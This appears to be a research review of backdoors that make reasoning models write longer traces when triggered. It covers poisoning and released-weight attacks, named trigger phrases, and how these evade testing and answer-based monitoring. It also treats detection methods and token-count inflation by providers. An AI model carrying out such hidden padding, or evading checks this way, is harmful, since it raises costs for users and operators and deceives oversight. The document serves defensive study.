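# Detecting hidden backdoors that inflate computation in reasoning models

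## What an inflation backdoor is and what a defender can see

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives a final answer. In this working, called the reasoning trace or chain-of-thought, the model restates the problem, tries an approach, checks intermediate results and abandons approaches that fail. The model reads and writes all text as tokens, each a word or part of one. The number of tokens in the trace varies widely with the question. OpenAI's current developer guide gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

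Commercial providers charge by the token, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic typically charges five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, customers pay the output rate for reasoning tokens even when the service does not return the text. Google likewise charges for the sum of a response's output and thinking tokens. A company that runs a model on its own hardware isn't billed by the token, but extra tokens still use processor time and electricity and delay the response. Anyone who can make a model write more can therefore raise costs for the people who use or run it.

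An attacker can use a backdoor to inflate a reasoning model's computation. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, in which an attacker plants a signal, called the trigger, in some of a model's training examples and pairs it with the behaviour the attacker wants. The trained model then behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. A trigger can be explicit, such as a particular word or sentence, or implicit, such as a style of wording or a sentence structure.

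An attacker can plant such a backdoor by poisoning training data. *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in November 2025) assumes an attacker who can alter only a fraction of the examples used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task. In each altered example, the attacker adds the trigger to the question and replaces the reasoning trace with a much longer one, but keeps the correct answer. The model still learns normal behaviour from the unaltered examples. The attacker might be a rival vendor who supplies a training set, or a contributor who slips examples into a public corpus.

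The attacker can also publish a finished model. In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who trains the backdoor into a model and uploads the altered weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to a platform such as Hugging Face. A developer downloads the model and builds a service on it. The attacker controls the weights but not the developer's systems, so they activate the backdoor by sending the service queries that contain the trigger.

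### The three conditions

An inflation backdoor is a backdoor whose effect is longer reasoning or output, not a wrong or harmful answer. Three conditions define it:

1. Without the trigger, the tampered model behaves like a clean one.
2. With the trigger, it writes a much longer reasoning trace.
3. With the trigger, its answer still passes whatever check the victim applies.

A backdoored model passes acceptance testing because it behaves normally without the trigger, and testers don't know the trigger phrase. It passes monitoring in use because its answers are acceptable, and most monitoring looks at answers. Liu and colleagues define a formal attack objective that rewards extra length only on questions where the triggered answer matches the one the clean model would have given. Yi and colleagues require comparable overall accuracy and a prompt that looks harmless to both human readers and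 automatic filters.

Published triggers are harmless-looking phrases, some rare and some common. Liu and colleagues mostly use "Painstakingly reexamine your ratiocinations", a stilted request to double-check the reasoning. They chose odd wording so that few people would type it by accident, and they suggest that a popular plug-in could insert it automatically through a prompt template. Li and colleagues instead built a backdoor into summarising models that responds to "briefly" and many of its synonyms, so that honest users set it off themselves. (This backdoor inflates the summary, not a reasoning trace.) The difference matters to a defender because a trigger that only the attacker sends will appear in a handful of requests from a few accounts, while one that honest users type will be spread across ordinary traffic.

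The third condition also separates inflation backdoors from P-DoS, a cruder, earlier attack that Yi and colleagues contrast with their own. In P-DoS, the attacker strips the end-of-text markers from poisoned examples, and the model, once triggered, writes meaningless text without end, which is easy to notice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction across the whole field in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*. They separate "overthinking", where the excess text stays on the task and the model still stops normally, from "unbounded drift", where the text strays from the task, the model can't stop, or both. They class BadThink and BadReasoner as overthinking, so a monitor that looks for endless loops would find little in either.

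### Measuring the inflation

The inflation ratio is a length with the trigger divided by a length without it:

inflation ratio = tokens with the trigger ÷ tokens without the trigger

The formula doesn't specify which model supplies the denominator, and papers differ. Liu and colleagues divide by the length of the clean model's trace on the same question in their reported results, but by the tampered model's own trace without the trigger when they state the attacker's goal. Li and colleagues also use the tampered model's baseline without the trigger, then repeat the measurement on a clean model as a control. They report percentages in which 100% means no effect, so 200% means a doubling.

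BadThink also counts an attack as successful on a given question only if the triggered trace is more than twice as long as the clean one. Suppose the clean model writes 300 tokens on an easy question and 2,000 on a hard one, while the tampered model, with the trigger, writes 900 and 3,000. The ratios are 3.0 and 1.5, so the attack succeeds on the easy question and fails on the hard one, and the average inflation ratio is 2.25. *RecurGuard* (Aziz and Kibria, 2026), a study of a different attack on reasoning length, instead divides the average length under attack by the average clean length. On these numbers that gives 3,900 ÷ 2,300, or about 1.7, which is below a doubling even though BadThink's average is above it.

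Small changes in the rule can also change the result. The main text of BadThink sets the threshold at twice the clean median, while the appendix compares individual traces. With a single median across both questions (1,150 tokens), the threshold is 2,300, so the easy question now fails and the hard one passes. If the tampered model has instead become wordier in general and writes 450 tokens on the easy question without a trigger, its triggered-to-untriggered ratio is exactly 2.0, which no longer exceeds the threshold. A team that has downloaded a tampered model often has no clean version to compare it with, so this is usually the only ratio it can calculate.

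What does this cost a victim? Liu and colleagues give an estimate for a model with 32 billion parameters (its adjustable weights) running on four Nvidia A100 graphics processors:

| Per request | Clean | Triggered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | about 300 | about 10,000 | about 33 |
| Time | 5–10 seconds | 3–5 minutes | 18–60 |
| Energy | about 0.005 kWh | about 0.13 kWh | about 26 |

The energy figures are calculated from elapsed time and the boards' average power, so they are rough and leave out cooling. The financial damage per request is small. At an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens, the extra 9,700 tokens cost just under ten cents, though a million such requests would cost about $97,000. A trace of 10,000 tokens is also well within the range that OpenAI describes as normal, and its length is suspicious only because this question should have needed 300 tokens.

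### Ordinary overthinking and decoy tasks

Untampered models also waste tokens. *Resource Consumption Threats* mentions long, repetitive traces on sums as simple as 2+3. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), another survey, reports that reasoning models' outputs on trivial problems can be tens or even hundreds of times longer than those of non-reasoning models, for a marginal gain in performance. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) compares traces with a minimum reasoning budget, the amount of reasoning a question requires, and studies what happens when models go past it. This is ordinary overthinking, so a wasteful trace alone is almost no evidence of tampering.

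The useful evidence for a backdoor is a trigger phrase that adds far more length in the suspect model than in a clean one. Ordinary overthinking depends on the question, so it appears under many wordings and in clean copies of the same model. In a backdoored model, adding the trigger phrase to a question turns a short trace into a long one. The comparison with a clean model is still necessary because wording affects clean models too. A request to check every step carefully, for example, ought to produce more steps. Li and colleagues found that their clean models also wrote noticeably longer summaries when synonyms replaced the word "tersely" in the instruction, though the poisoned models' summaries grew much more.

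A decoy-task attack works through the prompt and does not change the model. The attacker places a computation-heavy side problem in text the model will read, such as a web page or document that the system retrieves. Aziz and Kibria reproduce two published versions. OverThink inserts a Sudoku-style puzzle with an instruction to solve it before answering the user. ExtendAttack encodes the user's question in a mixture of number bases, so that the model has to decode it character by character. Often the model reaches its token limit while working on the side problem and never answers the user.

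In a decoy attack, the side task is in the prompt, and the trace shows the model working on it. The same prompt can also slow down a clean model, whereas a backdoor's trigger has no special effect on a model without the tampered weights. A defender can therefore test for a decoy by reading the retrieved text and checking whether the reasoning bears on the user's question, and test for a backdoor by changing the phrase or the model and measuring the computation again. Aziz and Kibria exclude training-time backdoors from their study and say that their results do not apply to them. A decoy detector may miss a backdoor if the padding stays on the subject.

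*FragToken* (2026) describes an attack that needs no trigger and makes a model write its text in more, smaller tokens under ordinary prompts. The token count rises without a matching growth in the visible text. This attack falls outside the definition used here, but it is a reason to count tokens rather than words.

### Who can see what

Aziz and Kibria sort defenders by what they can observe: the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an empty space where the reasoning would be, or only the final output. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3 can see the full trace, but the large commercial services withhold it. Anthropic offers summaries, though its newer models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI provides summaries on request for models that support them, and Google returns only summaries.

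For some checks, a summary is a poor substitute for the full reasoning trace. Anthropic uses a separate model to write the summary, so a check on sentence length or vocabulary would largely measure the summariser's style. Padding that repeats the same verification five times may also shrink to one line. But OpenAI and Google both report the number of reasoning tokens for each response, so a customer who cannot read the trace can still see that it was long.

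That number is only as reliable as the company that supplies it. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token Inflation* that the provider has the prompt, the reasoning trace and the answer, while the user typically has the prompt, the answer and a token count. They attacked three published schemes for auditing these counts and evaded all of them. In the worst case, a dishonest provider could overstate the amount of hidden reasoning by 1,469% on average without detection. Nothing suggests that the big providers do this. But a customer whose counts jump cannot tell from the counts alone whether the model reasoned for longer, which could be due to a backdoor, or the provider overstated the count.

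Defenders also differ in what they have besides the text. *MirageBackdoor* (2026) notes that people who download public models usually have the weights but not the training data, training code or training logs. Li and colleagues design their defence for this situation and assume that the defender has at most a small set of clean examples, which contain no hint of the trigger. A company that does its own fine-tuning can inspect the examples it trained on and, if the model it started from was clean, compare the fine-tuned model with it. Even without training logs, anyone who operates a service can log its prompts and token counts, but a customer sees only their own requests.

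### The checks, and who can run them

The main checks first appeared together in an appendix to BadThink, as a few lines of advice to defenders. Liu and colleagues suggest budget-aware monitoring, which raises an alert when token counts or delay jump while answers stay correct, and trigger mining, which searches for frequent word sequences associated with abnormal length. They also suggest decoding a request with and without paraphrasing (the paraphrase comparison) and watching the trace for stylometric drift, a change in measurable habits of style such as sentence length or variety of words. Finally, they recommend trying a mixture of triggers on a model during fine-tuning and recording where training data came from.

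The appendix lists ideas rather than a tested defence, and it gives no thresholds or procedures. For a working detector, one would want at least the true positive rate, which is the share of triggered requests or backdoored models it flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests or clean models it flags by mistake. Liu and colleagues tried only stylometry from the list, and they used it to test how well their attack hides.

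Later work has added more checks. Li and colleagues adapted trigger inversion to backdoors that lengthen a response. In trigger inversion, the defender tries to recover an unknown trigger by searching for inputs that produce the suspected effect. Aziz and Kibria's monitor for decoy tasks checks whether the reasoning is making progress on the user's question. The table shows these checks alongside what each defender has access to.

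| Position | What the defender holds | Checks it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or fine-tuner | Weights, training examples, full traces; request logs if it also runs the service | All of them, plus inspection of the training data |
| Operator of a downloaded model | Weights, full traces, request logs | Trigger inversion, length monitoring, trigger mining, paraphrase comparison, style and progress checks |
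| Customer who gets a summary | Own prompts, answers, token counts, summaries | Length monitoring, trigger mining in own requests, paraphrase comparison; style and progress checks only weakly |
| Customer who gets an answer and a count | Own prompts, answers, token counts | Length monitoring, trigger mining in own requests, paraphrase comparison |

A customer who receives an answer without a token count has only the delay as evidence of inflation, and delay also rises when the service is busy.

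## The known inflation backdoors and the traces they leave

Since 2024, researchers have published at least five designs for backdoors that lengthen a model's output, and some are much easier to spot than others. Two make the model write until it reaches the token limit. Two add reasoning that reads normally and ends in an answer, and one produces longer summaries than the user asked for. In their survey of resource consumption threats, Zhang and colleagues also mention sponge poisoning, another backdoor that prolongs output, and BitHydra, which flips bits in a model's weights.

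### Output that runs to the limit

Gao, Pang and colleagues described the earliest of the five, P-DoS (poisoning-based denial of service), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024). For less than a dollar, they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on ten examples, one of them poisoned. They asked the models to repeat a word or phrase a given number of times. On all 100 test requests, both models wrote 16,384 tokens, the maximum for one response. Models fine-tuned on ten clean examples averaged 489 and 584 tokens. The poisoning barely changed the length or quality of responses to ordinary prompts.

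In this version, the request for repetition is in plain view, with no hidden trigger, and the model responds with the same phrase thousands of times. A second version, for open-weight models, uses the phrase "in 2025 year" as a hidden trigger. In the variants that worked, adding this phrase to ordinary questions raised the average response from about 90–150 tokens to between 3,000 and 16,384. Most of these variants fill the extra length with repetition, counting or a recursive pattern, which a simple program can spot.

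*FragToken* independently re-tests two P-DoS variants on 50 triggered requests each. The repetition variant produced 6.29 times as many tokens as the untampered model, and a check for repeated sequences flagged every response. The other variant, apparently the one that Gao and colleagues had found strongest, produced only 1.02 times as many. P-DoS is therefore easy to detect when it lengthens the output, but the effect of at least one variant depends heavily on the set-up.

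Gao and colleagues also tampered with agents, which are models that operate software tools. When the trigger appeared, the agents ran a program that never finishes or a command that waits almost indefinitely. The delay arises in the tool, so counting tokens might reveal little of it.

A year later, *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described the Deadlock attack, which targets reasoning models. It makes a model write "Wait" or "But" after each finished step, so that it keeps reasoning instead of concluding. With the trigger present, four models hit a 4,000-token limit on every question from three mathematics benchmarks, while the untampered models averaged between 525 and 1,631 tokens. When the researchers raised the limit to 20,000 tokens for two of the models, one still reached it on every question and the other on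 93–98% of questions.

The traces are plainly abnormal. One question asks how many people John lost to if he arm-wrestled 20 and beat 80% of them. A tampered model answered it in 536 tokens without the trigger, but with the trigger its trace soon became a string of "Wait but wait but wait". A customer who can't read the trace would still see requests that use exactly the maximum number of tokens and return no answer. On a hard question, a single such request is weak evidence of a backdoor, because the untampered models also reached the 20,000-token limit 13–17% of the time on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

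The Deadlock trigger is harder to see than its effect. The experiments used five exclamation marks, but Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker could write "Hi" with Cyrillic letters that look the same as the Latin ones. Software that checks character codes would detect the substitution. The attack may also leave evidence in the weights, because it changes only the stored numbers that represent the trigger token. A defender who has the original public model could compare the two files and find the altered entry, unless the attacker also retrained the rest of the model.

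The third condition for an inflation backdoor is that the answer still passes the victim's checks. Three of the five designs are meant to meet this condition, but P-DoS and Deadlock do not.

### Reasoning that stops normally

BadReasoner, which Yi and colleagues published in July 2025, is triggered by a keyword such as "TODO", and repeating the keyword makes the reasoning longer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, their backdoored 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 135 tokens without the keyword, 315 with one and 458 with two. A control model, fine-tuned on clean examples, averaged 150 tokens without the keyword and about 130 with it. Across five models and three datasets, triggered responses were 2.2 to 5.8 times as long as the control's on the same prompts.

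The extra text consists of additional checks, which often begin with "Let's double-check" or "To be more thorough". In one example, the model has to work out how long a mother and daughter need to assemble a jigsaw puzzle. It used 117 tokens without the trigger, 289 with one keyword and 368 with two, and gave the correct answer each time. Clean reasoning models also double-check their work, so these phrases are weak evidence on their own. The increase in length with each added keyword is stronger evidence, since there is no ordinary reason for a second "TODO" to add 143 tokens to the average.

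The trigger can also be less conspicuous. BadReasoner worked with the keyword at the start of the prompt, and with the keyword replaced by "what do you think?", a sentence honest users often type.

BadReasoner's traces are short in absolute terms. With two keywords, they averaged 458 tokens on GSM8K, fewer than the 525 that what appears to be the same 7B model averaged in the Deadlock tests before tampering. The two studies used different samples of questions, but the traces are probably short because Yi and colleagues fine-tuned on examples with short reasoning, which made both the tampered and the control models terse. An alarm based on the public model's usual length would probably never go off, so the defender would have to compare the tampered model with its own untriggered behaviour.

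BadThink lengthens traces much more. Liu and colleagues report that its stilted trigger phrase made traces 30 to 64 times as long as the clean model's on GSM8K, and 7 to 18 times as long on MATH-500, which has harder problems. These ranges cover six models and two settings for the amount of padding. Settings with less padding gave ratios of about 4 to 14 on GSM8K, so an attacker can choose a smaller effect to stay under a threshold.

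The ratio is higher on GSM8K, the easier benchmark. Liu and colleagues suggest that its shorter questions lead to more open-ended reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the attack adds roughly the same number of tokens to every question, so the ratio is higher on easy questions, which have shorter clean traces. In the Deadlock tests, an untampered Llama-based model averaged 709 tokens on GSM8K and 3,852 on MATH-500, a gap about large enough to account for the difference in ratios. If this is right, a defender would find a similar number of extra tokens on easy and hard questions, and the attack would be clearest on easy ones.

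High ratios can also come from very short clean responses. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a hidden-trigger backdoor to show how a dishonest provider could inflate its customers' bills. Their largest ratio is 720, with responses limited to 4,096 tokens, so the clean responses must have averaged fewer than six tokens.

### A shared opening passage

BadThink's design may give it another visible signature, which Liu and colleagues did not test. All of its poisoned traces begin with the same long passage, optimised to sound fluent and fit the subject without contributing to the solution. A model trained on these examples may well open its triggered traces in a similar way, so traces for unrelated questions could closely resemble one another.

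The published excerpt makes this plausible. It contains a proposal to "reflect on the underlying logical scaffolding", a general function and a later discussion of fractal dimension, none of which refers to a particular question. In a single trace, this might pass for a rambling start, but a defender who found the same remarks at the start of twenty traces on different problems would have good reason to investigate.

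Chen and colleagues offer some indirect support. Their backdoor also uses one fixed passage across all poisoned examples, and an AI judge rated only 25% of the triggered responses as natural, against 98.5% of clean ones. They attribute such low scores to lengthy, repetitive or template-like text. But they used a different passage and studied visible responses, not reasoning traces.

Comparing traces for a repeated passage requires full traces from at least two triggered requests. It would fail if the model reworded the passage each time or if the attacker used many different passages. Liu and colleagues' own stylometric test measures features such as sentence length in each trace and doesn't compare wording across traces.

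### Long summaries after a request for brevity

The backdoor that Li and colleagues described in October 2026 lengthens the response itself. They fine-tuned four models to write short or long summaries on request, and poisoned 2% of the examples that asked for a short one. Adding the trigger "seriously" or "Tell me seriously" before the instruction made each poisoned model's summaries 6.2 to 7.3 times as long on a set of legal cases and 1.6 to 2.3 times as long on news articles. In clean models, these phrases changed the length by less than 7%.

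The increase in length roughly follows the training data, where the long reference summaries are about five times the length of the short ones in the legal set and about three times in the news set. A triggered summary therefore looks like one that a user might have requested. The short legal summaries average only 30 tokens, so even a sevenfold increase gives about 200 tokens, which no sensible limit would block. The anomaly is that the response is long when the request was for a short one.

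Li and colleagues also used an instruction beginning with "Briefly" as the trigger, while "Tersely" remained the normal way to ask for a short summary. The effect spread to words that weren't in the poisoned examples, such as "succinctly", "compactly" and "shortly". In the two Qwen models they tested this way, many of these words produced summaries nearly as long as those produced by an explicit request for a verbose summary. In clean models, the same words had a much smaller effect.

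This spread makes the attack harder to notice because no single phrase accounts for all the long responses. Blocking "briefly" would also leave the other words active. But the spread makes the attack easier to notice too, since some of the honest users who set it off may complain that they asked for a short summary and got a long one.

The table compares the five designs. Its column on answers gives the published results, and some of them need closer examination.

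| Design | Trigger | Reported inflation | Answers with the trigger | Visible signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-DoS | Open request to repeat, or the phrase "in 2025 year" | Up to 16,384 tokens, from about 90–600 in clean controls | Quality not reported | Repetition or counting without an end |
| Deadlock | A rare token such as "!!!!!", or look-alike letters | Runs to the limit in nearly all tests | Accuracy not reported; the attack aims to prevent an answer | "Wait" and "But" after finished steps; identical maximum token counts |
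| BadReasoner | Keyword, repeated for a stronger effect | 2.2–5.8 times the clean control | More accurate than the control in 25 of 30 comparisons | Repeated keyword; extra checks; length that rises with each repetition |
| BadThink | Stilted request for care | 7–18 times the clean model on MATH-500, 30–64 on GSM8K | From 14 points worse to 86 points better, by the paper's definition | General remarks unrelated to the question; possibly the same opening each time |
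| Li and colleagues | "seriously", "Tell me seriously" or "Briefly" | 6.2–7.3 times the model's own short summary on legal cases, 1.6–2.3 on news | Rated at least as relevant and consistent as short summaries | Long summary after a request for a short one |

### Do the answers stay the same?

BadReasoner mostly raises accuracy. Yi and colleagues tested 100 questions per dataset and compared each tampered model with a clean control that received the same keywords. The tampered model did better in 25 of 30 comparisons, equally well in two, and at most three points worse in the other three. On MATH-500 the gains were 20 to 36 points. Yi and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning helps, which fits the unusually short traces of their control models. The trigger may partly restore reasoning that the fine-tuning had removed, in which case some of the extra tokens are useful.

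Higher accuracy also means that some answers change. The tampered 7B model got 45% of MATH-500 questions right without the trigger and 64% with two trigger keywords. If both figures come from the same 100 questions, at least 19 answers changed. Comparing individual answers with and without the trigger would reveal these changes, but checking only for a drop in accuracy would miss them.

BadThink's accuracy figures are much harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues define the change as the clean model's accuracy minus the triggered model's, so a negative number is an improvement. Their discussion doesn't always follow this definition. In the caption to their table on a simpler attack, which just repeats the reasoning, they write that accuracy degrades as the repetitions increase. But the figures that fall steadily, from −6.67 to −29.09 on GSM8K, are improvements under the definition. They also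 cite +4.95 as an example of instability in small models such as the 1.5B one, but the results table lists that figure under the 14B model. The 1.5B model's figures are all negative, ranging from −21 to −82.

Some of the figures are also implausible. One 7B model has a change of −85.71 on GSM8K. If this is a difference in percentage points, the clean model can't have answered more than about 14% of questions correctly, yet a comparable 7B model scored 80% on the same benchmark in the Deadlock tests. Perhaps Liu and colleagues reversed the sign, or reported a relative change, or the clean model performed very badly in their set-up. If the sign is reversed, the trigger made most of the model's answers wrong, and the attack on that model fails the third condition. The paper doesn't give the accuracy scores needed to tell which explanation is right.

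Liu and colleagues also used only 15 inputs per setting, so one changed answer moves accuracy by almost seven points. If the trigger spoiled one answer in ten, 15 inputs would produce no spoiled answers about a fifth of the time. After the runs, they removed outliers and "degenerate traces", which may be the cases in which the attack broke the model.

Small samples can give misleading accuracy comparisons. In the Deadlock study, one tampered model scored ten points below the original on 50 mathematics questions without the trigger, but 2.4 points above it on 500 questions from the same benchmark. In BadThink, the 14B and 32B models' scores mostly changed by no more than one or two questions, which is consistent with no loss of accuracy but can't rule out a moderate one.

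BadThink's length setting is ambiguous too. Its values are 20,000 and 40,000 words in the main text, but the unit is characters in one appendix and tokens in another. At typical rates for English, 20,000 characters is about 5,000 tokens, while 20,000 words is more than 25,000 tokens. The measured ratios don't depend on the unit, but a defender can't use the setting to estimate how much padding to expect.

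Summaries have no single correct answer to preserve, so Li and colleagues had an AI judge rate their relevance and factual consistency. On both measures, the triggered summaries scored at least as well as the same model's short ones. A reviewer looking for errors would accept them, but a program that enforces a word limit would reject them because they ignore the user's request for brevity.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

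All five papers report experiments on models that the researchers tampered with themselves. Liu and colleagues describe a rival poisoning a training set and a plug-in inserting the trigger, but both scenarios are hypothetical. Gao and colleagues came closest to attacking a commercial system, since OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted their poisoned example. Yi and colleagues have released their code, so others could reproduce BadReasoner with modest effort. Victims of a successful attack would see correct answers and a higher bill, and might never report it, so a lack of known cases would be weak evidence that none exist.

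Chen and colleagues looked for inflation in live services. They sent each question twice, the second time with an added request for a longer response. A normal service should then write noticeably more. If the provider is inflating its output, the request should have less effect, because the model is already much less likely to stop. In tests on four open-weight models, this audit had an average detection rate of 85.1% and a false positive rate below 2%. It flagged seven of the 15 live services they tested.

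The seven flags do not establish that any of these services contains a backdoor. Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed step that lengthens the output, including a hidden instruction that the provider believes will improve its answers. In their experiments, such an instruction alone made responses more than ten times as long, and the AI judge still rated 97% of them as natural. A provider could therefore inflate its bills without tampering with the weights. The audit assumes that customers can see all the output they pay for, so its results do not apply to hidden reasoning.

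## Testing a model for hidden triggers before deployment

The simplest way to look for a backdoor is to check whether adding a particular phrase to a question makes the model write more. A tester picks a fixed set of questions, counts the tokens the model writes for each, then adds a candidate phrase to every question and counts again. Extra reasoning shows most clearly on easy questions. The test needs only token counts, so customers of a hosted service can run it. Testing 1,000 phrases on 20 questions, at 300 tokens per response, takes 6 million tokens, which would cost $60 at $10 per million.

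Many ordinary words also lengthen the output. Li and colleagues tested clean summarising models with an instruction in which they replaced "Tersely" with one of ten words, such as "Expanded", "exhaustive" and "prolong". The summaries of legal cases became 5.5 to 8.3 times as long, similar to the increase from their planted triggers on the same material. The tester therefore has to run the same phrases on a clean model, or at least exclude phrases that are explicit instructions to write more.

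A list is also unlikely to contain an unknown trigger. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CSO-LLM*, an earlier study of backdoors in text classifiers, that a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than three quadrillion three-token phrases. Trying them all at a million phrases a second would take about a century. A list of natural phrases would miss Deadlock's five exclamation marks or a "Hi" spelled with Cyrillic letters.

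The odds of finding a trigger are better than these numbers, because a phrase close to the trigger often works too. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) reports tests with random fragments of a five-token trigger. In a small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, though Phi-4-mini models were less susceptible. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also worked, and that their position in the prompt made little difference. Those backdoors produce a fixed sentence, insecure code or harmful answers, but something similar happens with summary length, where the effect of "briefly" spread to its synonyms. A sensible list of test phrases would therefore include many kinds, such as requests for care, requests for brevity, conversational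 filler and rare strings. If none of them lengthens the output, the tester has ruled out those phrases and perhaps similar ones.

### Searching for words that add length

Li and colleagues replace the list with a search of the vocabulary. Their detector looks for the phrase that lengthens the output most without being an explicit instruction to write more. It needs the model's weights and a small set of clean documents, each with a short and a long reference summary. They used 150 examples of each kind.

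The first quantity is the length gain of a candidate phrase z:

ΔL(z) = (1/N) Σⱼ ( |M(xⱼ ⊕ z ⊕ s)| − lⱼ )

Here xⱼ is one of N documents, s is the instruction "summarize the above text", and ⊕ joins pieces of text. M(…) is the model's response, the vertical bars give its length in tokens, and lⱼ is the length of the short reference summary. ΔL(z) is the average number of tokens by which the response exceeds the reference summary. In this version, z replaces the word "Tersely". To look for a trigger such as "seriously", the defender keeps "Tersely" and puts z in front of it.

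Maximising ΔL alone mostly turns up words like "Expanded" and "Detailed". An attacker has little reason to plant such a word, since it lengthens a clean model's output anyway. A defender could ban these words from the search, but *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) warns that an overly aggressive blacklist may remove part of the real trigger. Li and colleagues instead use a penalty called class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), which discounts a word according to how much it resembles a request for length inside the model:

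CSO(z) = (1/(N·N′)) Σⱼ Σₖ cos( φ(xⱼ ⊕ z ⊕ s) − φ(xⱼ ⊕ t), φ(xₖ ⊕ v) − φ(xⱼ ⊕ t) )

In this formula, t is the full instruction to summarise tersely, v is the instruction to summarise verbosely, and xₖ is one of N′ documents used with v. φ is the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, a list of numbers read from one layer. The first difference is the change in this state when the candidate replaces the terse instruction. The second is the change from a terse request to a verbose one. cos measures how closely the directions of the two changes match, from 1 for identical to −1 for opposite. The candidate "detailed" moves the state towards a verbose request and gets a high penalty, while a planted trigger should lengthen the response without moving the state so far in that direction.

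The search then maximises

J(z) = ΔL(z) − λ · CSO(z)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 500, a cosine of 0.1 costs a candidate 50 tokens of length gain.

For example, Li and colleagues used news articles to score single tokens on a small Qwen model that they had poisoned with the trigger "Tell me seriously". On length alone, "expanded" ranked first with a gain of 240.2 tokens, and "seriously" ranked 150th with 221.2. Their cosines were 0.124 and 0.073, so the penalty cut their scores to about 178 and 185, moving "expanded" down to 100th and "seriously" up to 7th. The tokens ranked above "seriously" included "Csv", "updatedAt" and "table", which have no obvious connection with long summaries.

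The rank matters because the search keeps only the ten best candidates at each step:

1. Score every English token in the vocabulary on its own, about 41,000 for Qwen3 models and 53,000 for Gemma3.
2. Keep the ten with the highest J.
3. Add every token to each of the ten, try all orders, and keep the ten best results.
4. Repeat with longer phrases until J improves by less than 10%.
5. Take the best phrase, z*, and declare the model poisoned if ΔL(z*) exceeds a threshold θ.

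The final decision uses the length gain without the penalty.

Li and colleagues set λ, θ and the layer using test cases made from the suspect model itself. They fine-tune five copies on clean examples and five on examples containing a known length backdoor with the trigger "cf nb". They then choose settings that recover this trigger and separate the two groups. The defender doesn't need an outside model known to be clean.

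This calibration may fail if the suspect already has a backdoor. Light fine-tuning may leave the backdoor in all five "clean" copies, and a threshold high enough to clear them might also clear the suspect. Li and colleagues state that the procedure works whether or not the original model is poisoned, but they list one threshold for all four models on each dataset (220 tokens for legal cases and 170 for news). They don't show what happens when a defender calibrates separately on each poisoned suspect.

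### How well the length search works

Li and colleagues tested ten poisoned and ten clean models in each setting. The table shows how many were declared poisoned, with and without the CSO penalty. A perfect detector would score 10 in the trigger columns and 0 in the clean ones. The paper's table has 100 for Gemma3-12B with "Briefly" under both methods, which must be a misprint for 10.

| Search | Model | Legal, "Tell me seriously" | Legal, "seriously" | Legal, "Briefly" | Legal, clean | News, "Tell me seriously" | News, "seriously" | News, clean |
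|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With penalty | Qwen3-0.6B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| With penalty | Qwen3-8B | 9 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| With penalty | Gemma3-1B | 8 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| With penalty | Gemma3-12B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Length only | Qwen3-0.6B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Length only | Qwen3-8B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
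| Length only | Gemma3-1B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Length only | Gemma3-12B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Across all settings, the search with the penalty flagged 193 of 200 poisoned models and 13 of 80 clean ones, a true positive rate of 96.5% and a false positive rate of about 16%. Without the penalty, it flagged every poisoned model but also 66 of the 80 clean ones, so a flag was very weak evidence that a model was poisoned.

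A false positive rate of 16% is still high for screening downloads. If one model in a hundred were poisoned, a defender who tested a hundred would expect about 17 alarms, 16 of them false. The detector is more useful for testing a model that is already under suspicion, or for choosing phrases to test more closely.

With the penalty, the search recovered most of the trigger tokens. For "Tell me seriously", it found 24 to 30 of the 30 tokens in each setting (three tokens in each of ten models), compared with 7 to 19 without the penalty. For "Briefly", which is two tokens long, it found 14 to 19 of 20. The length-only search found none of the "Briefly" tokens even though it had flagged every one of those models, so it had evidently flagged them because of other words.

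The length gains reported for the search, however, don't match those from the attack tests. In the attack tests, "Tell me seriously" made the small Qwen model's news summaries 2.3 times as long as its short ones. The short reference summaries average 65 tokens, which suggests a gain of about 85 tokens, yet "seriously" alone added 221 in the search example. Even "table", which ranked 3,479th on length, added about 200, well above the threshold of 170. The search probably ran under different conditions, perhaps with a higher output limit or an unusual choice of documents. A defender shouldn't copy the thresholds, and should check any recovered phrase on new questions.

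An attacker can also exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that resembles an open request. *CSO-LLM* tested this on ten models that classify reviews as positive or negative. The method found the trigger "magnificent" in either eight or all ten of the models, depending on the type of search, but missed "fabulous magnificent" in all ten. However, this choice of trigger made the backdoor less secret, because other positive words activated it at a median rate of 42%, compared with 13% when the trigger was neutral.

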